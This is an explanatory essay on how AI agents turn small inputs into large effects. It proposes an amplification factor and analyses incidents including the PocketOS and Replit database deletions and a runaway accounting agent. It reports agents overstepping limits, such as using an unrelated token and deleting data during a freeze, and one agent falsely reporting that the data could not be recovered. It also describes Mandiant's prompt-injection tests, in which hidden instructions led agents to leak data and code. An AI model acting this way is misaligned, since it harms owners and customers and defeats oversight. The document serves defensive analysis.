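# Small Inputs, Large Effects in AI Agents: How Actions Are Amplified, Limited and Tested

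## From an input to an action: how an AI agent works

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until it stops. Its actions are requests to other software, such as to query a database, make a payment or delete a file. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists several kinds of agent, including chat assistants that run code, agents that browse the web and agents that work inside a programmer's own environment. A small input can have a large effect because an agent can act many times on one request, and some of its actions affect many records at once. A single message, damaged value or ambiguous instruction may lead to thousands of requests, a large bill or the loss of a database.

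In a case that came to light in September 2026, an accounting agent made more than 15,000 high-cost API calls (paid requests to other software) in under an hour. Nobody had attacked the agent, but it ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. The case is from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a special report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, and the figures are from Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026).

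Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells the events and credits them to the same Mandiant report. A financial-services provider had assigned the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger and given it direct read and write access to internal billing databases. The agent found a corrupted null value (a null marks a missing entry in a database) and passed the record to a formatting tool, which failed. The agent then tried repeatedly to correct the record, and each attempt triggered more paid calls. The totals work out to at least four calls a second, at roughly three dollars each. Churchill runs a small firm that operates its own agents, but his account is second-hand, so the mechanism is less certain than the totals.

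### The parts of an agent

The model in the accounting agent could not spend money by itself, because a language model only takes in text and produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which gives the name of a tool followed by the values to pass to it, in an agreed format. The orchestrator, an ordinary program around the model, picks out the tool call, runs any checks its programmers wrote, and sends the request to the database or the paid service. It then adds the reply to a transcript of the task and passes the whole transcript back to the model.

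One turn of the loop, in symbols, is

aₜ = M(cₜ),  rₜ = T(aₜ),  cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ + rₜ

where cₜ is the transcript at turn t, M is the model, aₜ is the tool call it puts out, T is the tool and rₜ is the tool's reply. The plus sign means joining text end to end. The loop ends when the model puts out a final answer in place of a tool call, or when the orchestrator cuts it off. Nothing in the three expressions limits the number of turns. If a deployment needs such a limit, somebody has to add it.

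Plenty of software has a language model in it and no loop. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* sorts systems into four levels:

- At level 0, one request leads to one model call.
- At level 1, a request sets off several calls in a fixed order.
- At level 2, the model picks a branch, but only at points that the designer fixed in advance.
- At level 3, the model decides freely whether, when and how to call tools, may revise its own plan, and decides when to hand control back to the user.

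At levels 0 to 2, a designer can list every path through a system. At level 3, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that picks one of five tools at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰ possible sequences, or nearly ten million, not counting the different values it might pass to each tool. Going by Churchill's description, the accounting agent belongs at level 3. A fixed sequence with no retry would have stopped when the formatting tool failed.

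Credentials are the keys, passwords and tokens that the orchestrator uses to show other software that it is allowed to act. A service that receives a valid credential generally carries out the request without checking what led to it. The accounting agent's credentials let it write data as well as read it. Churchill argues that the task required only reading the ledger and at most proposing changes, and he blames the write access for the disrupted transactions. That is plausible, though thousands of requests in an hour can also slow a shared database without changing any records. InfoQ (2026) similarly attributes another runaway cloud bill, from the DN42 incident, to one credential with unrestricted rights to set up cloud resources. It argues that with a narrower credential, the call would have been blocked and the five-figure cost avoided.

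An agent may also have memory, sub-agents or both. Memory is text that the orchestrator saves from one run and inserts into the transcript of a later one, so a wrong conclusion in the first run can become an input to the second. Sub-agents are agents that a model starts with a tool call. Each has its own transcript, often holds the same credentials as the first agent, and returns a report that enters the first agent's transcript like any other reply. Neither Help Net Security nor Churchill mentions memory or sub-agents in the accounting case, so a single loop seems to have been enough.

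### Inputs, and who can write them

Here, an input is anything that enters the transcript. The user's request comes first. Retrieved documents, tool replies and error messages arrive later, and the model receives all of them as text. A well-built conventional program keeps a customer's name in a field, where it cannot become a command. A transcript has no such fields, so only the model's training inclines it to treat the owner's instructions differently from a stranger's sentence. NVIDIA identifies this lack of separation between instructions and data as the root of prompt injection, in which somebody plants text that the model follows as an instruction.

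Prompt injection is direct when the attacker is also the user, and the effect then mostly stays within that person's own session. It is indirect when the attacker's text enters someone else's session, for instance through a web page the agent retrieves. NVIDIA rates the indirect form as more serious.

Outsiders can write to more of these inputs than an agent's owner may expect. An earlier edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from March, describes how its testers did this in client systems during 2025. In one case, they put instructions into an image displayed at one pixel by one, which no human user would notice but the model read and followed. In another, they used a flaw in access permissions to write a prompt into a user's profile, which made the agent email private data to the testers every time that user logged in. In a third, they sent a chatbot a message containing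 hostile code. The chatbot handled the code safely in its reply, but the application saved the raw message to its log. When the testers asked the chatbot to summarise the log, the system loaded the code into an automated browser and gave them access to other cloud resources.

Outsiders can influence tool replies in the same way whenever the tool fetches something from outside. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* reports a demonstration by the security firm Forcepoint in which a poisoned source kept returning further topics to look up, and a research agent without limits made 500 tool calls to research them. Outsiders can also write part of an error message, even though the message comes from the owner's software or a supplier's, because error messages often quote the value that caused the failure, and an outsider may have supplied that value.

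The null value in the accounting case was accidental. An accidental fault enters the transcript by the same route as a planted instruction, and the orchestrator may be unable to tell them apart. Churchill concludes that no adversarial testing would have caught the failure, because no adversary caused it. That conclusion is too strong, because a tester who deliberately fed the agent broken records might well have found the failure, whether or not the test is called adversarial.

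### Why an agent's error does not end as text

When a chatbot makes a mistake, it puts a wrong sentence on a screen, and a person reads it and decides what to do. According to NVIDIA's engineers, if a system has no tool that can take a sensitive or physical action, the main risk from manipulating the model is misinformation, however complicated the workflow.

When a model has tools, the orchestrator may carry out the model's mistake, and the result is added to the transcript the model works from next. Suppose a model misreads order 4172 as order 4127. A chatbot would describe the wrong order, and the customer would object. An agent instead looks up order 4127 and, because the request is valid, receives a genuine record with the correct name, price and address for that order. It then refunds the order, emails that customer and perhaps saves a note for next time. Every reply the agent receives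 after the misreading is accurate and consistent with it, so the only evidence of the error in the transcript is the original message, several steps earlier.

The same feedback also repairs mistakes, which is a large part of why people build loops. If order 4127 had not existed, the database would have returned an error and the model could have reread the message. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from the period of GPT-4, gives the example of a model that browses the web and revises its queries based on what it finds, which can answer more accurately than one that cannot. Whether a loop corrects an error or builds on it depends largely on whether the tool's reply reveals the error. The formatting tool's failure did reveal that something was wrong with the record, but by Churchill's account the agent tried harder when the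 useful response was to stop and ask a person.

The loop makes it hard for the owner to tell, before or after a run, which actions a suspect input could affect. One technique, taint tracing, marks a run as soon as untrusted data enters it, then blocks sensitive tools or requires fresh approval before each use. In a fixed sequence, the mark covers a known set of later steps. NVIDIA notes that in a level 3 system, untrusted data can travel round the loop to any later component, which makes tracing it almost intractable in the general case.

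### The refund agent, and where software can refuse

The example from here on is a simpler agent, which handles refunds for an online shop. The shop has 10,000 orders on file, averaging $60 each, or $600,000 in all. The agent has three tools: one looks up orders, one issues refunds through a payment company, and one sends email. The shop's credential with the payment company is valid for refunds on any order. A customer asks for a refund on order 4127, which cost $60, because it arrived broken. The shop's policy allows the refund.

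In a normal run, the orchestrator places the shop's instructions and the customer's message in the transcript. The model outputs a call to look up order 4127, which returns a record with the date, the price and a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout. The model then outputs a call to refund $60 for the order, the payment company confirms it, and the model outputs a third call to email the customer. Only the refund call moves money. The credential would have allowed a refund of $600,000, although the shop meant to allow only $60.

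Ordinary software could refuse at several points along that path.

| Point on the path | Whose software | What it could refuse here |
|---|---|---|
| Before text enters the transcript | The shop's orchestrator | Instructions hidden in the message or the delivery note |
| Between the model's tool call and its execution | The shop's orchestrator | A refund for any order but 4127, or for more than $60 |
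| At the credential check | The payment company | A refund outside what the credential covers |
| Under the receiving service's own rules | The payment company | A second refund of an order already refunded |
| Between a tool's reply and the next turn | The shop's orchestrator | Another turn after a set number of calls or failures |

The first of these is the weakest, because software has to recognise a harmful instruction however it is worded. The second is easier, because by then the instruction has become an order number and a sum. A person can also step in at this point. NVIDIA suggests manual approval before sensitive tools run, as a last resort where the owner can neither clean the incoming data nor trace it.

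Different parties control these points. In their white paper, Shavit and colleagues distinguish the developer, who trains the model, the deployer, who builds the system around it and connects the tools, and the user, who sets the task. They imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required explicit approval for purchases, the user could have kept purchasing authority to themselves, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues observe that when so many parties could have prevented the purchase, each can blame the others.

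As a simpler safeguard, the shop might tell the agent in its instructions never to refund more than one order. The model will probably comply, but the instruction is only more text in the transcript, and a long run, a confusing error or a planted instruction may outweigh it. A line of code in the orchestrator that compares the requested sum with $60 gives the same result whatever the transcript contains. Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders’ AI threat list* (2026) reports similar advice from the consultancy PwC: where an outcome must be correct every time, an agent's work should pass through a control that the agent cannot influence.

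Such a control can still catch only problems in the details it checks. Help Net Security describes another Mandiant test, in which the testers persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise and gave it an access token for their own repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The assistant then copied sensitive internal code to the testers' account. The company's list of approved domains did not stop this because it included GitHub and did not check who owned the repository. A rule that the refund agent may send money only to the shop's own customers would have the same gap and would allow all 10,000 refunds.

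## What counts as a disproportionate effect

Suppose that one message led the refund agent to refund all 10,000 orders. The shop would lose $600,000 over a complaint about a $60 order. The amplification factor expresses that disproportion as a ratio:

A = E / R

where E is the effect that followed the input and R is a reference effect in the same unit. Here A is 600,000 / 60, or 10,000. The figure means little until somebody states what E counts and where R comes from.

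### The unit and the reference

The agent makes three tool calls for a normal refund, so it would need 30,000 calls to wrongly refund all 10,000 orders one at a time. If its tools also accepted lists of orders, it could refund them all with three calls.

| What E counts | Normal refund | All orders, one at a time | All orders, in bulk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 3 | 30,000 (factor 10,000) | 3 (factor 1) |
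| Money refunded | $60 | $600,000 (factor 10,000) | $600,000 (factor 10,000) |
| Orders changed | 1 | 10,000 (factor 10,000) | 10,000 (factor 10,000) |
| Systems involved | 3 | 3 (factor 1) | 3 (factor 1) |

A shop that monitored only the number of calls would notice nothing unusual about the bulk run.

The number of tokens, the fragments of text that providers count to measure a model's use, can grow much faster than the number of calls, because the model rereads the whole transcript at every turn. If each call adds the same amount of text, the model reads n(n + 1)/2 times that amount over n calls, not counting the opening instructions. An agent that makes 300 calls when 3 would be enough makes 100 times as many calls and reads about 7,500 times as many tokens.

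An effect is commonly compared with one of three references. The first is the same task run normally. For the customer's complaint, that is a $60 refund, which gives a factor of 10,000. The second is the authorised effect, the largest effect that the person or rule behind a request meant to allow. The shop's policy allowed $60, so the factor is again 10,000. The third is the attacker's cost. If an attacker spent $5 worth of time writing the message, the factor is 120,000. If it took 200 such attempts to find a message that worked, the cost was $1,000 and the factor falls to 600.

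The normal run and the authorised effect give the same answer here only because the agent normally does what the shop wants. If a fault made it refund every order twice, a normal run would cost $120, so a double refund would have a factor of 1 against the normal run and 2 against the authorised effect. If the customer had only asked for a delivery date, both references would be $0 and the ratio would be undefined, so the difference, E − R, would be more useful.

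The attacker's cost helps show whether an attack is worth attempting, but accidents like the accounting case have no attacker. The accounting agent's 15,000 calls are 1,000 times the normal number if a reconciliation usually takes 15 calls, but only 10 times if it usually takes 1,500.

### The older measure from network attacks

The idea comes from research on denial-of-service attacks, which overload a victim's internet connection. In one kind of attack, the attacker sends a small request to a public server and forges the return address, so that the server sends its larger reply to the victim. Rossow, in *Amplification Hell*, a conference paper from 2014, defined the bandwidth amplification factor for such attacks:

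BAF = bytes from the server to the victim / bytes from the attacker to the server

He counted only the content of the messages, not the headers added to send them across the network. He also defined a packet amplification factor, which compares numbers of packets instead of bytes.

Rossow measured 14 protocols by sending requests to servers he found online. The largest factor came from NTP, which computers use to set their clocks. An 8-byte request could make an NTP server list its recent clients in up to 100 packets of 440 bytes, or 5,500 times the size of the request. The average factor was 556.9 across the NTP servers and 4,670 for the worst tenth of them. At a factor of 4,670, an attacker needs about 0.02% of the bandwidth that reaches the victim.

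Much of this method suits AI agents. For NTP, the average factor was 556.9 in bytes but only 3.84 in packets, so the choice of unit mattered as much as it does for refunds. Rossow reported the worst servers separately because an attacker can test servers beforehand and use only those with the largest replies. An attacker can likewise try many wordings on an agent and keep the one that does the most damage, so an average alone would understate the risk. The abused requests also used legitimate features, such as the NTP client list, which is a debugging aid. A server that sends the list is working as designed, just as the refund tool is when it refunds 10,000 valid orders.

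Rossow's factor divides bytes by bytes, but a customer's message is measured in words and a refund in dollars. Dividing dollars by words would make a long complaint look safer than a short one that led to the same refund, so an agent's factor needs a reference effect as its denominator. An agent may also act differently on identical messages, so one run isn't enough to establish its factor. Rossow's factor also doesn't depend on who sent the request. An administrator who requests the client list to debug a server gets the same large reply as an attacker, although nothing has gone wrong in the administrator's case.

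### Large effects that somebody wanted

People use agents because a short request can do a lot of work, so a large effect is not disproportionate if the requester wanted it and was entitled to cause it. Suppose a developer tells an agent to delete all million rows of a test database, and means it. The effect is much larger than that of an ordinary command, but it equals the authorised effect, so the factor between them is 1. A definition that ignored what the requester intended and was authorised to do would class every successful bulk job as an incident.

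OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, gives an example in its scoring system for agent risks. An agent told to clear a cache (a store of temporary files) treats the request as an order to delete the root directory, which contains everything else on the machine. The request authorised only the deletion of some temporary files, so any other deletion is excess.

Approvals are harder to judge, because what a one-word "yes" authorises depends on the question. If an agent lists the 400 servers that a deployment will change, the person who types "yes" authorises all 400. If the agent has discussed only one server and asks whether to continue, the person has authorised a change to that one, and a deployment that changes all 400 exceeds the approval by a factor of 400. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) describes a related risk, that an agent's polished and confident explanation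 can mislead people into approving a harmful action. Such an approval reasonably covers only what the explanation described.

An alarm can also have a large effect that is proportionate. One correct sensor reading may shut down a chemical plant at great expense, as the engineers who wrote the shutdown rule intended. In a hypothetical case from OWASP, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to a water-treatment agent, which shuts off a city's supply and starts decontamination. If the engineers authorised a shutdown only for real contamination, the whole effect is excess. But they may have set the threshold low and accepted some false alarms in order to catch real ones. That would allow for a shutdown caused by ordinary sensor noise, but not one caused by malware.

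Reversibility affects the harm more than it affects the factor. Suppose the payment company lets the shop cancel refunds within an hour, and the shop recovers all but 100 of them. The factor is then 10,000 for money sent and 100 for money lost. Nobody can recall the 10,000 emails. Even if the shop could undo everything, the agent would still have acted on 10,000 orders when it had permission for one. In joint guidance from April 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend classifying agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Treating reversibility separately makes sense because an undo function that works in a test may be slow or incomplete during an incident.

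Whether an effect is disproportionate depends partly on what the requester is entitled to ask for, because an attacker also wants a large effect. The agencies describe an insider who asks a software-update agent to clean up the firewall logs as well as install a security patch on every device. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, although the insider is outside the privileged IT group and has no authority to order the deletion. In the refund case, too, the shop's policy determines what effect is authorised, not the customer's message.

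A serious objection to this definition is that people often don't record their intentions. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to "Plan my day efficiently." The agent cancels a doctor's appointment and family events to improve its productivity measures. The user never said which events it could cancel, or how many. Afterwards, the user would probably say that those events were off limits, but a person who has just suffered a loss may set a stricter limit than they would have beforehand. A company facing a claim for damages has a stronger reason to do so.

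The authorised effect is sometimes impossible to calculate, as the objection shows, but it is still the right standard for judging whether an effect was disproportionate. The best evidence of it is a written policy or limit that existed before the run, followed by what the requester saw and approved, and then the history of the same task. History can mislead, since a shop that normally makes five refunds a day may be justified in making 5,000 after a product recall. Where the evidence supports several plausible values for the authorised effect, an investigator can give a range. If the agent cancelled eight events and the user might have accepted the loss of one or two, the factor is between 4 and 8.

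### Related terms that mean something else

Sensitivity is how far an agent's action changes when its input changes slightly. Suppose the refund agent pays $60 in cash when a customer writes "please refund order 4127" and $60 in store credit when the customer writes "order 4127 should be refunded". The agent is sensitive to wording, even though the amount stays the same. An agent that refunds every order whatever the customer writes is insensitive to wording but has a factor of 10,000. Sensitivity and a large factor occur together when a small change, such as a missing digit, turns a normal run into a disastrous one.

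Sensitivity is easy to confuse with variation between runs. OWASP's scoring system includes non-determinism as a trait, defined as variance in output or action for identical inputs. Ghosh and colleagues attribute such variation to an agent's internal state and its surroundings at the time. A tester who tries each wording once can't tell whether the wording or chance changed the result, so each wording needs several runs.

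The blast radius is everything an agent could change with the access it holds, whether or not it does. For the refund agent it is $600,000 in refunds, even on a day when the agent makes only one correct refund of $60. Dividing the blast radius by the reference gives the largest possible factor for refunds, 10,000. That maximum doesn't apply to the agent's spending on repeated model calls, which can rise even if it makes no refunds. Ghosh and colleagues instead describe blast radius in terms of the sensitivity of the data and the scope of the agent's actions, so an agent that could only read medical records might still have a large one.

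Excessive permissions are access beyond what a task needs. The shop's credential is excessive for a conversation about one order. A payroll agent may need authority to pay 5,000 employees, and one wrong rate of pay could affect them all. Removing unnecessary access would reduce the potential damage from the refund agent but not from the payroll agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow inherits that access and can change contracts and approve payments. The excessive permissions determine how much damage the attacker can do through that tool, but the breach might cause no damage if the attacker never uses the access.

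Prompt injection can cause amplification, but either can occur without the other. The accounting agent's null value led to amplification without an injection. If a planted instruction diverts the customer's $60 refund to an attacker's card, that is theft, but the factor is still 1 because it measures the size of the effect, regardless of who receives the money.

A large effect doesn't require a cascading failure, in which a fault spreads from one component to others that depend on it. The refund agent could pay out $600,000 without passing an error to any other agent. A fault can also weaken as it spreads. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, instructions planted in retrieved text became less effective from one stage of the system to the next.

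### How official and industry lists word the risk

The phrase closest to the subject is "unintended control amplification". Ghosh and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, list it in their abstract among the new risks of agents, alongside tool misuse and cascading action chains. They never define it, and their tables of risks and definitions omit it, though the tables cover several things it might include, such as wrong values in a tool call and needlessly long sequences of actions. A reader could reasonably take the phrase to mean either that an agent gains more control than its owner intended or that a small amount of control has too large an effect, which are different problems.

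OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, published in December 2025, lists cascading failures as ASI08. Security companies summarise the entry slightly differently. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* describes a single fault or malicious event that spreads across linked agents and amplifies harm through their chained actions. Tenable likewise describes an error or false signal in one agent that spreads to others. Snyk's *Cascading Failures* also includes spread across tools and workflows, and explains that ASI08 is distinguished by how a fault spreads, whatever its origin.

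The accounting agent apparently worked alone, so its runaway calls would not count as a cascading failure under Palo Alto Networks' or Tenable's wording, but they might under Snyk's. The calls also don't fit neatly under tool misuse, a separate entry that Palo Alto Networks ties to manipulated prompts or control of privileges. A company using the list to classify incidents could therefore put the same event under different headings, or under none. All three summaries mention amplification or amplified damage, but none gives a baseline for measuring it.

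OWASP uses "amplification" in another sense in its scoring system, AIVSS. The starting point is CVSS, the industry's standard score from 0 to 10 for the severity of a software flaw. The system then adds an uplift for the agent in which the flaw sits:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for traits such as the agent's autonomy, the reach of its tools, its lasting memory and its interactions with other agents. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 with weak or no safeguards and falls to 0.67 with strong ones. For the water-treatment agent, OWASP uses a CVSS score of 6.9, an F of 7.5, a T of 0.97 and an M of 1. These give an uplift of about 2.26 and a final score of 9.2, which moves the flaw from medium to critical.

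The formula includes neither the number of calls nor the amount of money. The refund agent could have the same score in a shop with $6,000 of orders as in one with $600,000, unless the assessor rated the impact differently in the CVSS part. The uplift also fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so it can be largest for the mildest flaws. A flaw that starts at 9.4 can gain at most 0.6. OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal. They rank flaws, but the step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in real damage as the step from 9 to 10. AIVSS may help a security team decide what to fix first, but its uplift cannot replace an amplification factor.

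The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners come closer to describing the problem in the accounting case. They warn that agents may chain tools or actions in unexpected sequences, "amplifying the impact of minor errors into major operational or security issues." This can happen without an attacker or a second agent, so the warning covers a null value as well as a planted instruction. The agencies also say that excessive privileges can amplify the impact of a single compromise. Their warning about minor errors doesn't include a unit of measurement or a threshold for a major issue. To turn it into a rule for the refund agent, the shop would have to choose both. For example, it could measure dollars refunded per customer message and set the limit at the price of that customer's order.

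## One call that changes a great deal

The accounting agent ran up its bill over thousands of calls, but in April 2026 another agent deleted a company's live database with a single call. One call can change any number of records, depending on which ones it selects and what the credential permits. The damage also depends on what else relies on those records and whether anyone can restore them.

### An empty order number

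Suppose the shop's staff sometimes need to refund a whole batch of orders after a product recall. The programmers therefore let the refund tool accept several conditions, such as an order number, a product code or a delivery date. The tool refunds every order that meets all the conditions it receives. If O is the set of orders on file and Q is the set of conditions in the call, the tool refunds

S(Q) = {o ∈ O : o meets every condition in Q}

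Removing a condition from Q can enlarge S(Q) but never shrink it. When Q contains only "order number is 4127", S(Q) contains one order. When Q is empty, no order can fail a condition, so S(Q) contains all 10,000 orders in the file.

The model might leave the order number empty because the customer forgot to give one, or because a lookup returned a record with that field blank. The result depends on how the programmers handled blank values.

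| What the tool does with a blank order number | Orders refunded | Money sent |
|---|---|---|
| Returns an error | 0 | $0 |
| Looks for an order whose number is blank | Normally 0 | $0 |
| Uses the last order it looked up | 1, possibly the wrong one | About $60 |
| Ignores the blank field | 10,000 | $600,000 |

Ignoring blank fields makes sense in a search tool, where someone who fills in only a date wants every order from that date. The same code is dangerous if programmers reuse it for refunds. A filter can also be too broad without being empty. If the model passes a product code but no order number, the tool refunds everyone who bought that product.

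Sometimes a request doesn't state the limit. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier on Security, 2026) points out that people always leave part of a request unsaid, and that an agent sent for coffee might buy a coffee plantation. A person given the same request would usually work out the missing part from context or ask. An agent with a large enough credit line could buy the plantation in one call.

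The shop's credential would not stop such a call, and the payment company's rule against refunding an order twice would not stop it either, because each of the 10,000 refunds would be the first for its order. If the shop pays its suppliers from the same account, those payments might then fail, and the loss would reach businesses that had nothing to do with the complaint. The shop might be able to cancel the refunds within an hour, but only if somebody noticed in time.

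A limit on the number of calls does nothing here. If an agent can make at most n calls, and no call can have an effect larger than m, then

E ≤ n × m

For the refund tool, m is $600,000. Even a limit of one call allows the whole loss, and the shop would need at least three calls for a normal refund. Limiting calls helps only when something else, such as a maximum sum per refund, makes m small.

### PocketOS: what the founder reported

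PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. The deletion happened on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The fullest account is by the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He gives this sequence:

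1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes before they reach customers.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, which is a virtual disk.
3. It looked for an API token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
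4. It sent Railway one request, `volumeDelete`, with the identifier of one volume. Railway's software carried out the request without asking for confirmation.
5. The production database, the one customers were using, disappeared along with the backups on the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds.

The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

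Unlike the refund call with no order number, this request specified exactly one volume, so a rule requiring every deletion to name a single item would have allowed it. The effect was large because that volume held a whole company's live data and the token could be used to delete it.

It is less certain why the agent sent the request. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details supplied by the chatbot. That caution is justified because a model writes such an explanation after the event, and asking why it did something wrong invites an admission of guilt.

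Crane also says that the agent violated every safety rule it had, and that those rules match Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's. But the rule the agent quoted bans destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, and a request to delete a disk at a cloud provider is not a git command. The deletion plainly went against the rule's purpose, but a software check based on its exact words would not have stopped it.

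### What Railway and others established

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume through Railway's API. He also confirms that the API deleted volumes immediately, although Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo the same action.

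Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, so every token was "effectively root", with unlimited power. Abdelwahab disagrees. He says a token could be limited to an account, a workspace or a single project, or even to one environment, and that this one had the widest scope, though he concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. By his description, a narrower token could have kept the deletion out of production. But those scopes limit only *where* a token works. He mentions finer permissions only for a separate login system meant for outside apps, so Crane may have been right that he couldn't create an ordinary token that only edited domains.

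They also differ about the backups. Crane believed they were deleted with the volume, citing Railway's documentation. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard, but Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that Railway restored the data from these in about an hour.

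That hour excludes the wait before it. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still had no answer about whether the data could be recovered. On 27 April, he posted that Railway had recovered it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). On the Saturday, three months of bookings had appeared to be lost, but by the Monday the loss was a weekend's disruption and the work of reconciling the improvised records with the restored ones. PocketOS could not have planned on the disaster backups because it had not known they existed.

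Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API. The delay would have stopped this deletion from becoming permanent, but a database can be emptied in other ways. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a post on Railway's forum, the customer docrocket-mad asked the company to look for a disaster backup after one such accident. The command in the title deletes a named group of tables and anything that depends on them but leaves the disk in place, so a delay on deleting disks may not help.

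### Replit: a deletion during a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a programming agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. Most of the other details come from Lemkin's posts and the agent's own replies. Fortune mentions more than one unauthorised command, so the agent may have made more than one call.

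The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. LatestLY (2025) reproduces posts in which Lemkin first passes on the claim that Replit had destroyed every version of the database, then says that the rollback had worked. A false report like this can make a recoverable deletion permanent if the owner gives up and overwrites what was left. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's statement if he had known what he learned afterward.

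Replit began separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. NDTV (2025) also reports that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. During the freeze, the agent had still been connected to the production database. Of these changes, separating the databases does the most to limit what a single call can do, because an agent without that connection can't delete the production database, whatever the model outputs.

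### Amazon S3: a mistyped command

A much larger disruption in 2017 did not involve an AI agent. It affected S3, the Amazon storage service where many websites and other Amazon services keep their files. *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2017) is AWS's own account.

At 9:37 a.m. on 28 February, an authorised employee was investigating a slow billing system. Following an established procedure, the employee ran a command to remove a small number of servers, but entered one of its inputs incorrectly. The command removed more servers than intended, and these also supported two other parts of S3. One was the index, which records where every stored object is. The other was the placement system, which finds space for new objects and needs the index to work.

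Both had lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart. Amazon had not fully restarted either in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously since, so the safety checks took longer than expected. S3 couldn't serve any requests until 12:26 and didn't return to normal until 13:54, more than four hours after the command. Other services in the region that stored data on S3 also failed, including parts of Amazon's server rental business. For the first two hours, Amazon couldn't update its public status page because the software for editing it relied on S3.

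AWS does not say how many servers were removed, so nobody outside the company can calculate an amplification factor in servers. The number would also understate the damage. Removing the same number of servers from a part of S3 that nothing else depended on might have gone almost unnoticed.

AWS says the tool let the employee remove too much capacity too quickly. The company changed it to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a part of the system below its minimum required capacity. The slower pace gives people time to notice a mistake. The minimum works even if nobody notices, because the tool can check how much capacity would remain without information about what the employee meant to type. The equivalent for the refund agent would be a rule that no call may take the shop's account below a set balance.

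### A mailbox for one email

In the cases so far, whoever sent the command apparently did not expect such a large effect. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stated how large the effect would be and went ahead. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of agents that had email accounts and lasting memory and could run any command on their own virtual machines. People and agents talked on Discord, a chat service.

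One agent, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher, Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, emailed it a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. After Ash revealed on Discord that a secret existed, she told it to delete the email, but its mail program had no delete command. Ash listed several alternatives, including a reset of the entire account, and noted that a reset "would delete ALL emails, not just one". It recommended that Natalie delete the message from her own sent folder.

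Natalie asked for the reset. The agent kept looking for other methods, then offered the reset again as a "nuclear" option. She approved it, then approved it again when the agent asked once more, and the agent ran the command. It lost access to its mail, and Chris had to reinstall the mail setup by hand. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the email on the mail provider's website because the reset had affected only the local setup.

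The call deleted no emails from the provider's server, but it cut off all access to the mailbox. Natalie had no authority to order any deletion from Chris's system, so none of the effect was authorised.

Shapira and colleagues attribute the outcome to a lack of common sense about consequences, and argue that the agent didn't realise its owner would also lose the mail setup. That can be only part of the explanation, since the agent had already written down the main consequence. It also asked for confirmation, the safeguard Crane wanted from Railway, but it asked the person who was pressing for the deletion and had nothing to lose by it. Confirmation would have protected Chris only if the agent had asked him.

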